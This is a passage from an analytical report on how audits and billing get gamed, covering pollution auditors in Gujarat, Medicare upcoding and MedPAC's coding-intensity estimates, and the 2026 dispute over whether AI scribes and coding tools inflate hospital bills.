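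The Danish result depends on the third party not wanting to help the taxpayer cheat. An employer can normally deduct wages as a business cost, so it has a reason to report them in full. If the employer paid part of the wage in cash and neither side reported it, the employer's report would be false but would still match the worker's return.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

A third party can also depend on the organisation it checks. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An outside firm measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the regulator, but the factory chooses and pays the firm. An auditor who reports too many violations can expect to lose the client.

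In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found signs that some auditors were not taking the pollution measurements. Factories under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost about 40,000 rupees.

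Working with the regulator, they ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system,

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the factory, usually within a couple of weeks;
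- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

To test how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges take readings at a sample of factories that still used it, without telling the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

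Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the other factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

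Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory no longer paid it and someone might repeat its measurements. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

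The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes. They probably depended on one another. Auditors might have accepted higher pay alone without reporting more accurately, and repeat readings alone would have left them with a reason to please the factories that hired them. In the audit formula, a 20% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is at least four times the gain. Random assignment lowered the gain, since a lenient auditor could no longer expect the same factory to hire them again, and this made a 20% chance of detection a stronger deterrent.

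About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, so even honest auditing provided no information about them. The study also covered only small and medium-sized plants in two regions of one state. Still, it measured the effect of honest reporting on pollution itself, whereas most studies of gaming measure only the accuracy of the decision.

### Letting a model choose whom to audit

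None of these experiments used AI to decide whom to check. Tax authorities already use statistical models for this, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) simulated giving the US tax agency more powerful ones. Using data from 2010 to 2014, it compared a simple model, similar to those the agency had long used, with two more flexible machine-learning methods. Each model ranked taxpayers by how likely they were to have misreported, and the simulation audited the top 0.644%, matching the average audit rate in those years.

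The more flexible models placed a heavier burden on lower-income taxpayers. This may be partly because the models ranked returns by whether they were wrong, and a small mistake on a simple return can be easier to predict than a large one on a complicated return. An insurer that ranked claims only by the chance of an error could similarly end up auditing small practices with untidy paperwork while approving a hospital chain's costlier but better-documented claims.

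A simulation on old tax returns cannot show how taxpayers would react to a new model, because they filed those returns before the model existed. To measure their reaction, a tax authority would have to let a model choose the audits in some randomly selected districts and let inspectors or a lottery choose them in others. It could then compare the money recovered and, more importantly, the returns people filed the following year. A model might find more fraud at first and less later, once accountants learned which returns it did not flag.

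### From people and factories to organisations with AI tools

The researchers in Kenya improved the model without changing the source of the data, which cut the disclosed rule's error by 11%. In Denmark, evasion was close to zero where someone other than the taxpayer supplied the figure. In Gujarat, false reports fell by 80% once the auditors no longer depended on the factories and faced repeat checks, although the factories, pollutants and legal limits stayed the same. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked. But the results give a payer good reason to ask, before spending heavily on a better model, where its data come from and who pays the person checking them.

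The Gujarat study is the most relevant to organisations because both the auditors and the factories were businesses. Both groups responded to money and to the risk of detection much as the theory predicts. A large billing company has more at stake than a Kenyan phone owner and would probably respond at least as strongly.

AI tools would change how hard it is to fake the behaviours that the Kenyan rule relied on. In the formula, c is the difficulty of changing a behaviour, and halving it doubles the response, so a tool that made every behaviour half as hard to change would double the amount of gaming. The problem is bigger if the tool makes all behaviours about equally easy to change, because the robust rule worked by moving weight from texts to features that were harder to fake. A language model can write a detailed history of a complex illness almost as easily as a single line about a cold,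 which could leave a payer with few features in the note that are hard to fake.

An AI scribe records what people say during a medical visit. An outside company makes it, but the practice chooses and pays for it, as the factories did with their auditors, so it is not fully independent. If one scribe's notes support higher bills than another's, practices have a reason to prefer it and its maker has a reason to keep it that way, even if nobody at either company lies. A payer has the same problem if it hires a firm to review claims and pays it a share of whatever it refuses.

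Repeat checks are also harder in medicine than in a factory. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later. Pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are always lower than the repeats has probably been cheating. After a doctor's visit, a second doctor could still confirm that the patient has diabetes, but not how much thought the first doctor gave it during the visit.

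It is even harder to find an equivalent of the Danish employer. A laboratory that sends a blood result straight to the insurer comes close if it gains nothing from the result. A private Medicare plan is a poor equivalent because it earns more through risk adjustment when a doctor exaggerates a diagnosis. The plan's submission can then match the doctor's records in every detail even though both are wrong.

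## Upcoding in billing records before generative AI

Medicare has paid hospitals by diagnosis since the 1980s, and its claims files show what hospitals billed before and after each price change. Claims do not show intent, so economists look for changes in recorded severity that follow changes in price when patients' health has not changed. If the payment for a complication rises in October, November's patients should be about as sick as those from the previous November. If many more of them are recorded as having complications, and the increase is largest where the payment rose most, the higher payment is the most likely cause.

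### Pneumonia and hospital ownership

*Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Hospitals could place these patients in several DRGs, and the most expensive one paid about $2,000 more. An earlier version, *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, reports that between 1989 and 1996 the share of these patients placed in the most expensive DRG rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit ownership. For a hospital with 500 such patients a year, a rise of 37 points would be worth about $370,000.

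The share of pneumonia patients coded in the top group dropped significantly after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity over their billing. This suggests that for-profit hospitals had not simply attracted sicker patients, since lawsuits would not change how sick patients were. The drop is still a poor measure of how many earlier codes were false, because hospitals may also have become too cautious to use the top group for patients who belonged in it.

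Non-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones were almost as likely to upcode as their competitors, so ownership alone did not explain the practice. Some of the growth in recorded severity under the DRG system was also legitimate. According to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012), Medicare expected some growth from the start because hospitals had kept such poor records.

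### The price change of 1988

Hospitals with different owners may also treat different patients, which makes their billing hard to compare. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, ran a cleaner test by studying a reform that changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Many DRGs came in pairs, and before 1988 a patient could qualify for the higher-paying DRG in a pair through either complications or age. Medicare then found that patients without complications cost about the same whatever their age, so it dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices.

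According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, the price of the upper group rose by 11% on average and the price of the lower one fell by 6%. Even modest changes like these can greatly widen the gap between the two prices, which is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to record a complication. If the upper group had paid $5,000 and the lower one $4,000 (invented figures), the gap would have grown from $1,000 to $1,790.

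Dafny used a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals shifted their coding towards the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, which brought them an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in extra payments. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the affected diagnoses, or that they treated those patients more intensively or better. Sicker patients would normally need more care, so hospitals seem to have changed how they coded patients who were about as sick as before.

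Even this design doesn't show whether the new codes were honest. Before 1988, a hospital had no financial reason to record an elderly patient's complications, because her age alone put her in the higher-paying group. Some of the complications that appeared afterwards must have been real ones that hospitals hadn't recorded before. Comparing pairs with large and small price changes shows that hospitals recorded more complications because of the money, but they could have done so by searching harder for real ones.

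The reform also affected who ran the hospitals. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, calculated that a hospital could add five or more percentage points to its operating margin just by upcoding. Hospitals with more "room to upcode", meaning more unclaimed revenue from upcoding, were more likely to replace their management with a team of for-profit managers. Managers who did not upcode were therefore at some risk of being replaced by managers who would.

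More recent hospital data show a similar trend. In 2021, the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospital stays billed at the highest severity level had risen by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019. The average length of those stays had fallen, though sicker patients would be expected to stay longer. More than half of the stays billed at the highest level reached it because of just one diagnosis. This evidence is weaker than Dafny's because there was no sudden price change that would help isolate the effect of money from other changes in those years, including the switch to new diagnosis codes in 2015.

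### Private plans and their members' diagnoses

One extra diagnosis can raise Medicare's yearly payment to a private plan by thousands of dollars. In an example from MedPAC, a plan would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if he also had vascular disease on his record.

Plan members may differ in health from people in traditional Medicare, so a gap between the two groups' average scores is weak evidence of upcoding. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by using county averages, which cover both groups. Suppose a county has an average score of 1.0 and a fifth of its people move into private plans. If the healthiest people move, each group's average changes but the county's does not. If the county's average rises to 1.02, the plans have most likely recorded more illness in the people who moved. If those people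 were of average health, their scores would have risen by about 10%.

Geruso and Layton found that private plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. The gap was larger when the insurer and the medical practice were closely integrated. The estimate would be too high if the counties where private plans grew fastest were also getting sicker for other reasons.

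MedPAC uses a simpler calculation that it can repeat every year:

coding intensity = (plan risk score ÷ traditional risk score) ÷ (plan demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score).

The demographic scores predict spending from age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether the person lives in an institution, so adding a diagnosis can't raise them. In 2024, among people who had been in Medicare long enough for diagnoses to count, the average risk score was 1.186 in private plans and 1.028 in traditional Medicare, a ratio of 1.153. The ratio of demographic scores was 0.999, which means those factors predicted almost the same spending for both groups. MedPAC attributes the whole difference between the two ratios, 15.4%, to coding. Including new members, whose scores don't yet depend on diagnoses, lowers the figure to 14.7%.

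The law requires CMS to cut plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset this. For 2024, a 5.9% cut lowers the excess in their scores from 14.7% to 7.9% (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079).

MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10% too high before the cut and 4% too high after it, which will cost Medicare $22 billion. That is less than a third of the $76 billion it expects Medicare to overspend on plan members. Favourable selection, the plans' tendency to attract people who cost less than their scores predict, adds another $57 billion. Without either effect, the plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than traditional coverage.

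*MA Overpayment Ledger*, a page on a personal website, still attributes $40 billion of an $84 billion estimate for 2025 to coding. MedPAC has since reduced its coding figure for that year to $28 billion. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* gives $28 billion as the figure for 2026, but MedPAC's report gives it for 2025.

Most of the recent decline reflects a new risk formula that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026. It drops or limits diagnoses that plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. When MedPAC applied both formulas to 2024 data, the coding gap was 8.8 percentage points smaller under the new one. The same records now produce lower scores, so the decline isn't evidence that plans have become more restrained in their coding.

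Plans find extra diagnoses mainly through health risk assessments and chart reviews. A health risk assessment is a questionnaire and check-up, sometimes at the member's home. In a chart review, the plan's staff search medical records for conditions missing from the doctor's bill. MedPAC looked for diagnoses that appeared only in these sources, with no sign that a doctor or hospital had treated the condition that year. These diagnoses accounted for about $34 billion in payments in 2023, and for roughly half of all coding intensity. Such a diagnosis might be false or describe a condition cured long ago, but it might also describe a real illness that the plan neglected.

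In 2024, coding by the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Insurers that code less are at a disadvantage, because those that code more can spend part of their extra revenue on dental care and other benefits that attract members. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs*, the MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran says the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game". MedPAC illustrates the advantage with two plans that have identical patients and costs. The plan with a risk score of 0.97 can offer $15 a month in extra benefits, while the one that has raised its score to 1.03 through coding can offer $52. A third plan, with a score of 0.97 and the highest possible quality rating, can offer $49, so in this example extra coding funds slightly more benefits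 than top quality does.

### The insurers' objections

MedPAC's calculation assumes that people of the same age and sex, with the same Medicaid and institutional status, are equally healthy on average. If plan members are sicker, honest diagnoses will look like aggressive coding, which MedPAC (2026) lists as a limitation. When MedPAC tested the assumption by adding race and the original reason for joining Medicare, such as disability, the estimates moved by less than one percentage point. This offers limited reassurance, because people who match on all these facts can still differ in health. If plans instead attracted healthier people, they would be coding even more intensively than MedPAC estimates.

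A stronger reply is that other researchers, using their own methods, have reached slightly higher estimates than MedPAC. A study MedPAC cites followed people as they switched from traditional Medicare to private plans and put coding intensity at 18.6% for 2021. Several other recent studies also produced estimates slightly above MedPAC's.

Plans tell Medicare in their bids what they expect to spend on standard care, and these bids provide another check. With no correction for coding or selection, the 2026 bids would imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would spend on the same people. Recent studies have found savings of only 12% to 16%. MedPAC's corrections reduce the implied saving to 18%, which is much closer. This supports MedPAC's estimate of the combined size of the two effects but is little help in determining how much each contributes.

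CMS could have cut risk scores for 2026 by more than the legal minimum of 5.9% but decided not to. In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), the insurers' trade association AHIP treats that decision as a rejection of MedPAC's estimate of 16% for 2025. But CMS has never gone beyond the minimum, even in years when the measured gap was much larger, so its decision is weak evidence about the size of the gap. AHIP's view that 16% was too high has better support, because MedPAC has since lowered that estimate to 12%, mainly after obtaining newer data.

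Buck (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes private Medicare plans. The memo cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5% to 2%, while MedPAC puts it at 10%. The two figures are comparable only if both describe scores before the 5.9% cut. In that case, by the CMS figure, the cut takes back more than coding adds, and plans are underpaid. If the CMS figure instead describes what remains after the cut, it should be compared with MedPAC's 4%, and the two estimates differ by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

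Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* sides with MedPAC and argues that the cut is probably too small, even after further changes CMS had proposed for 2027.

The Becker's article *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* quotes an industry statement that MedPAC ignores Medicare Advantage's "superior value" to patients and taxpayers. MedPAC agrees that the extra payments finance benefits that members like, and it does not present them as profit. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* adds that the total includes the effects of rules that Congress wrote, such as quality bonuses. These are fair points about whether the programme is worth its cost, but they are not evidence that the diagnoses are accurate.

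### Fuller records or false ones

Even if the insurers' critics are right about the size of the gap, the extra diagnoses may be accurate. A doctor in traditional Medicare usually earns the same for a visit whether she lists two of the patient's conditions or five, so she may leave some out. A private plan that lists all five then has high coding intensity and an accurate record. Medicare still overpays the plan, as MedPAC says, because it set the price of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

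Measurements not made for billing can help show whether patients in private plans are sicker or whether the plans just record more diagnoses. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory results and medical records to measure how common certain conditions were. After adjusting for age and sex, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Yet another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often in the diagnoses used for payment.

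This is good evidence against the claim that plan members are sicker, at least for these conditions, but much weaker evidence of lying. Obesity is easy to see and easy to leave off a bill, so the plans may have been recording real cases that other doctors omitted. The same study also found more diabetes in private plans, so the insurers' argument can hold for some diseases.

The pattern within diabetes is harder to explain by thoroughness alone. Plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. Careful doctors would find some overlooked complications, but so would anyone searching for the diagnoses that paid most. CMS responded by giving all three levels of diabetes the same payment weight, which removed the reward for choosing a higher level without requiring CMS to decide who was coding honestly.

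Auditors can check diagnoses against the medical record. According to MedPAC, audits of 2007 data found overpayment rates well above 10% for most of the contracts examined, and 71 of 90 later audits found net overpayments. But an auditor may reject a real illness because the doctor documented it poorly, or accept a false diagnosis because it also appears in the doctor's note. Coding intensity is a different measure, which compares coding in Medicare Advantage with coding in traditional Medicare. A code that is unsupported equally often in both leads to overpayments to the plan but doesn't add to the difference between them.

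Intent is even harder to establish. The same rise in severe pneumonia codes could come from a manager who ordered staff to exaggerate, a consultant who taught them the official definitions, or a coder who resolved every doubt in the hospital's favour because nobody ever complained. Telling these apart requires emails, training materials and witnesses, which investigators can obtain but economists generally cannot.

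### What the record suggests about AI

These studies found shifts between neighbouring codes where the rules leave room for judgement. They would miss a clinic that had always billed for imaginary patients, because its claims would not change with the price. If insiders use AI to make similar shifts, they will rely more on drafting models than on attacks against the payer's model.

The history also suggests watching organisations more closely than individual doctors. A hospital receives the DRG payment, and a doctor on its staff may receive none of it. MedPAC summarises a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on family doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which receive a share of private plans' risk-adjusted revenue. After the doctors joined, the risk scores of their patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. There was no matching rise in the care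 those patients used or in risk scores based on their prescriptions. The same doctors had not produced such scores before, so the new employers' methods and incentives are the likely explanation. However, no study here compares organisations with individuals who face the same reward, and a doctor who owns her practice has the motives of both.

Insurers deserve the same scrutiny as hospitals. MedPAC cites company material from 2020, before chatbots became common, that suggests some plans and their contractors used AI to pick out the medical charts most likely to yield extra revenue. An insurer can run one model to find exaggeration in the bills it receives and another to find more diagnoses for the bills it sends to Medicare.

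AI could make coding practices change faster. The shift in pneumonia codes took seven years, during which hospitals presumably had to train people and revise their routines one at a time. A single update to an AI scribe or coding tool can change the notes of every doctor who uses it.

Researchers can still apply the old test to these tools. A tool that only makes records more complete should add diagnoses that bring no payment about as readily as those that do, and it should remove unsupported codes as well as suggest new ones. If its additions are concentrated among diagnoses that bring payment, and shift when CMS changes the prices, the tool is responding to payment, whether or not anyone who built or used it meant to deceive.

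## AI-assisted medical coding and the dispute over rising bills

Many American hospitals and clinics now use one AI tool to draft the medical note and another to search the patient's record for diagnoses to put on the claim. Insurers blame these tools for rising costs, while hospitals and vendors say they record illnesses that busy doctors used to leave out. Both sides have money at stake, and both may be partly right.

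### From a conversation to a billable diagnosis

An AI scribe drafts a note from the doctor's conversation with the patient, and the doctor is supposed to correct and sign it. A coding tool then searches that note, along with laboratory results, older notes and the patient's list of known problems. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool looks for further diagnoses the hospital could bill, or for combinations that would move the stay into a higher-paying DRG. Human coders used to do this by reading charts. The software can search every chart, and the scribe gives it longer and more specific notes.

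Suppose a woman loses a lot of blood while giving birth. The next morning, a blood test shows that she is low in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Her doctor expects her to recover and writes nothing about it. A coding tool finds the result and suggests "acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia", or anaemia caused by sudden blood loss. Under the coding guidelines, an abnormal result isn't a diagnosis until a doctor records what it means, so someone has to ask the doctor. If the doctor agrees, the hospital can add the code, and the stay may count as one with a complication. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, has drawn attention to codes like this one. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association as saying that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory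 values", which makes them easy for AI to find.

An AI scribe can raise a clinic's revenue in three ways, according to Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health (Advisory Board, 2026). An exhausted doctor may write just enough to justify a level 3 visit, while a scribe's fuller note shows that the same visit qualified for level 4 or 5. Scribes also suggest codes that the doctor might have left out. And a doctor who spends less time typing can see more patients. The first two raise the bill for the same care, but in the third the extra revenue comes from additional care, so a rise in revenue alone is poor evidence of upcoding.

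### What the buyer pays for

Vendors first sold AI scribes as a way to reduce burnout. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how the sales pitch has moved towards revenue. After Doximity gave doctors a free scribe, other vendors could no longer distinguish their products by transcription and began to compete on what the software does with the transcript. One of them, Ambience Healthcare, announced in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

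Wennberg and colleagues collected similar claims. One scribe vendor advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. SmarterDx, which sells a coding tool, promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent and says it found $11.3 million a year for one hospital group. Some hospital groups have also invested in companies that make coding tools. Cedars-Sinai, for example, has invested in Fathom, and Mass General Brigham has invested in CodaMetrix.

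A hypothetical example shows how a buyer's interests can shape a tool. If checking a suggestion costs a hospital $30 in staff time and a confirmed diagnosis adds $3,000 to the payment, the hospital gains from any type of suggestion that doctors confirm more than 1% of the time. It will want a tool that misses very few diagnoses, even if most of the suggestions are wrong. Software could also look for codes the record does not support, but then the hospital would pay $30 per check and lose $3,000 for every error it found. It would have a financial reason to run that search only if it feared an audit.

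A vendor that judges its product by added revenue will therefore tend to improve the first search and neglect the second. Some added codes will probably be false even if nobody asks for false ones, because a doctor who sees dozens of prompts a day may accept a few without much thought. Dai and colleagues recommend switching off any feature that accepts suggestions automatically. The American Hospital Association defends these tools, but in a letter to the government its senior vice president Thompson (2026) recommended vendor testing to reduce hallucinations, meaning invented content, in AI coding tools.

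### The March 2026 study

The best-known evidence against the tools is a study by Wennberg and colleagues, which the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published in March 2026. They worked with Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data partner, and analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from commercial insurance plans with about 62 million members.

The researchers first looked at DRGs that pay more when the patient has a complication or accompanying illness, and measured how often hospitals billed the higher-paying version. In the 10% of hospitals where this share grew most, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the rest, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. (Digital Health Insights reported that complex coding in the first group had "increased 59.8%", but that is the level it reached.)

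They then compared one diagnosis, anaemia after childbirth, with blood transfusions, which are reliably recorded in claims. They grouped hospitals by whether the recorded rate of anaemia had grown by at least 30%. The table shows the percentages of maternity admissions with the diagnosis and with a transfusion.

| | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
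|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All hospitals | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

One Blue Cross plan also audited a hospital system among the country's largest outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of maternity admissions there with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The plan checked a set of these cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

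Wennberg and colleagues put the extra maternity spending at $22 million over the whole study period. The association's summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same amount but says it arose "in one year". The researchers also estimated that inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024 and that more intensive coding caused about a fifth of the rise, or 1.8 percentage points.

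### How well the study holds up

The contrast between the two groups of hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted hospitals by the growth they were measuring, so the group chosen for fast growth was bound to show it. Some hospitals probably fell into that group by chance, since the study included hospitals with as few as about 250 maternity admissions over three years, or around 21 a quarter, where one extra case moves the quarterly rate by almost five percentage points. Hospitals selected this way will tend to start below average and finish above it, as these did.

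The figures for all hospitals avoid this problem, because the way the hospitals were grouped could not have produced the overall rise of 2.5 percentage points in recorded anaemia. The overall rates also suggest that the fast-growing group was large, so the change was not confined to a few extreme cases. If all three rows of the table cover the same hospitals, that group must have handled about 27% of maternity admissions for the overall rate to rise from 6.8% to 9.3%.

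The study's conclusion that the top 10% of hospitals drove much of the growth in complex coding is also doubtful. If all hospitals were the same size, a 13-point rise in a tenth of them would add 1.3 points to the national average, and a 4.2-point rise in the rest would add about 3.8. The top tenth would account for only about a quarter of the growth.

Catching up could explain part of the rise in anaemia at the fast-growing hospitals. They began at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere, and may have been overlooking real cases. Reaching 8.2%, the final rate at the other hospitals, would account for about half of the fast-growing hospitals' 8.3-point increase. But they reached 12.3%, and catching up explains the rest of the increase only if the other hospitals were still missing many cases.

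Transfusions are an imperfect check on the diagnosis. Doctors usually reserve them for severe anaemia and often treat milder cases with iron, so a hospital that started recording mild cases would report more anaemia without giving much more blood. Even the hospitals with little growth gave only about 13 transfusions for every 100 cases of anaemia they recorded in 2025. The fast-growing hospitals went from 20 per 100 to 10. Their ratio could have fallen because they had recorded mainly severe cases and began adding mild ones, or because they began recording doubtful ones. Transfusions in these hospitals also rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2% of admissions, though from a very low base.

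The audit is better evidence because a doctor read the charts. If the audited cases were typical, at most 4.7% of the system's maternity patients had both the code and the illness in 2024 (a fifth of 23.5%). Some of the added codes could be real cases that the system had missed in 2022, but most would be wrong. Still, the insurer chose an extreme hospital system and used its own doctor, and the study gives neither the number of cases nor the criteria. The criteria matter because a code can meet the official coding guidelines, which accept the treating doctor's statement, without meeting an insurer's clinical definition.

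The study is weakest on the role of AI, because Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used it. They relied on timing, vendors' press releases and surveys. In one 2024 survey, nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI. But in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex coding, the share coded as complex had already risen by 3.5 points by early 2023, more than a quarter of the whole increase, during what the study treats as a baseline period before much AI adoption. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* likewise measures a $2.6 million rise in spending on a blood problem in new mothers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Medicare records show that hospitals increased their coding long before generative AI, and the same consultants and older software could have kept increasing it.

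The cost estimates also assume that the share of patients with complications did not change. The researchers compared actual spending with what it would have been if the mix of simple and complex stays had stayed the same. Suppose that a simple stay costs $10,000, a complex one costs $15,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%. The method then attributes an extra $250,000 to coding, even if 50 more patients really did have complications. The researchers compared diagnoses with treatment only for anaemia after childbirth, so they did not check most of the estimated cost in this way.

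### From millions to billions

The association soon published much larger totals. Its press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, estimates that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. The March study covers only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure, which is most of the total.

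In a second inpatient estimate, published in September 2026, the association found that more intensive coding had cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the cost comes to less than $10 per member over two years. The earlier $663 million estimate covers different insurers and years, so the difference between the two doesn't show how fast the problem is growing.

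The new analysis also compared recorded diagnoses with treatment for patients who had major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage among these patients rose by 55%, and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Recorded anaemia also increased, but transfusions did not. This makes it less likely that the March result was limited to maternity wards.

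Luke Chalker, a data executive at the association, told Reuters that the gap between diagnosis and treatment suggests AI is finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients". The evidence better supports the claim that patients are not sicker than the claim that AI is responsible, since a hospital that hired more human coders would produce the same gap. The additional conditions may also be real. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, concedes that there "may be an element of correct coding", although she considers upcoding with the help of technology more likely.

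### The hospitals' and vendors' reply

The American Hospital Association rejected the September estimate, saying it lacked context. The association had argued a month earlier, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), that patients are older and have more chronic disease, and that those still treated in hospitals are sicker on average because simpler treatments have moved elsewhere. It also said that changes in coding rules have altered billing patterns, and that clinicians are legally responsible for every code whether or not they use AI.

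Some of this is persuasive. If simple operations move to outpatient clinics, complex cases will make up a larger share of hospital stays even if nobody's health or coding changes, and the Blue Cross method would count that as a cost of coding. This could explain much of the gradual increase at ordinary hospitals. It is a poor explanation for maternity care, because most births still take place in hospital and new mothers are not an ageing population. It also doesn't explain why the audited system's use of the anaemia code across all its admissions rose from 5.8% to 10.9% while other hospitals in the same market went from 4.5% to 5.1%.

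The fact sheet also cites a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. This index averages the payment weights of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more intensively. Evidence from outside the billing system, such as laboratory results or death rates, would be more convincing.

The association accuses many insurers of describing their members as sick when Medicare sets their payments and as healthier when hospitals send bills. This is a fair point about insurers' motives, and the record of private Medicare plans supports it, but it doesn't make the hospitals' own codes any more accurate.

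The companies that make the tools argue that they correct years of under-recording. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports their view that the billing system is at fault. An expert on the hospitals' side, quoted by HFMA (2026), similarly attributed the increase in the March study to more accurate documentation. Dai and colleagues, who have no product to sell, agree that under-recording is common. Busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how hard a decision was. At Texas Oncology, a group of cancer clinics, the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe, and cancer patients may well have four conditions worth recording.

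Insurers and hospitals seem closer in private than their public statements suggest. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, brought together insurers, hospitals, vendors and investors. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Trang (2026) of STAT News that the investors, insurers and hospitals had all accepted that scribes increase coding intensity. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them, so outsiders cannot check how widely they agreed. The institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) quotes one insurer's representative who even accepted the hospitals' account of the patients, describing "a sicker population" whose illnesses AI is helping to record.

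The same speaker then called for lower prices. As with private Medicare plans, fuller records raise total spending even if every bill is correct, because today's prices were set when records were less complete. AI could therefore be costing an insurer money even if the hospital it accuses of cheating has billed correctly.

### Smaller effects in academic studies

University researchers have studied scribes with better information about who used them. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, examined 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Of the 1,565 physicians, 698 adopted a scribe. The researchers compared the change in their billing with the change among the others:

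effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

The subtraction removes permanent differences between the two groups and any trend that affected both equally. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than they otherwise would have. Medicare uses these units to price a doctor's services, and at its 2025 rates the increase is worth $3,044 a year. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week.

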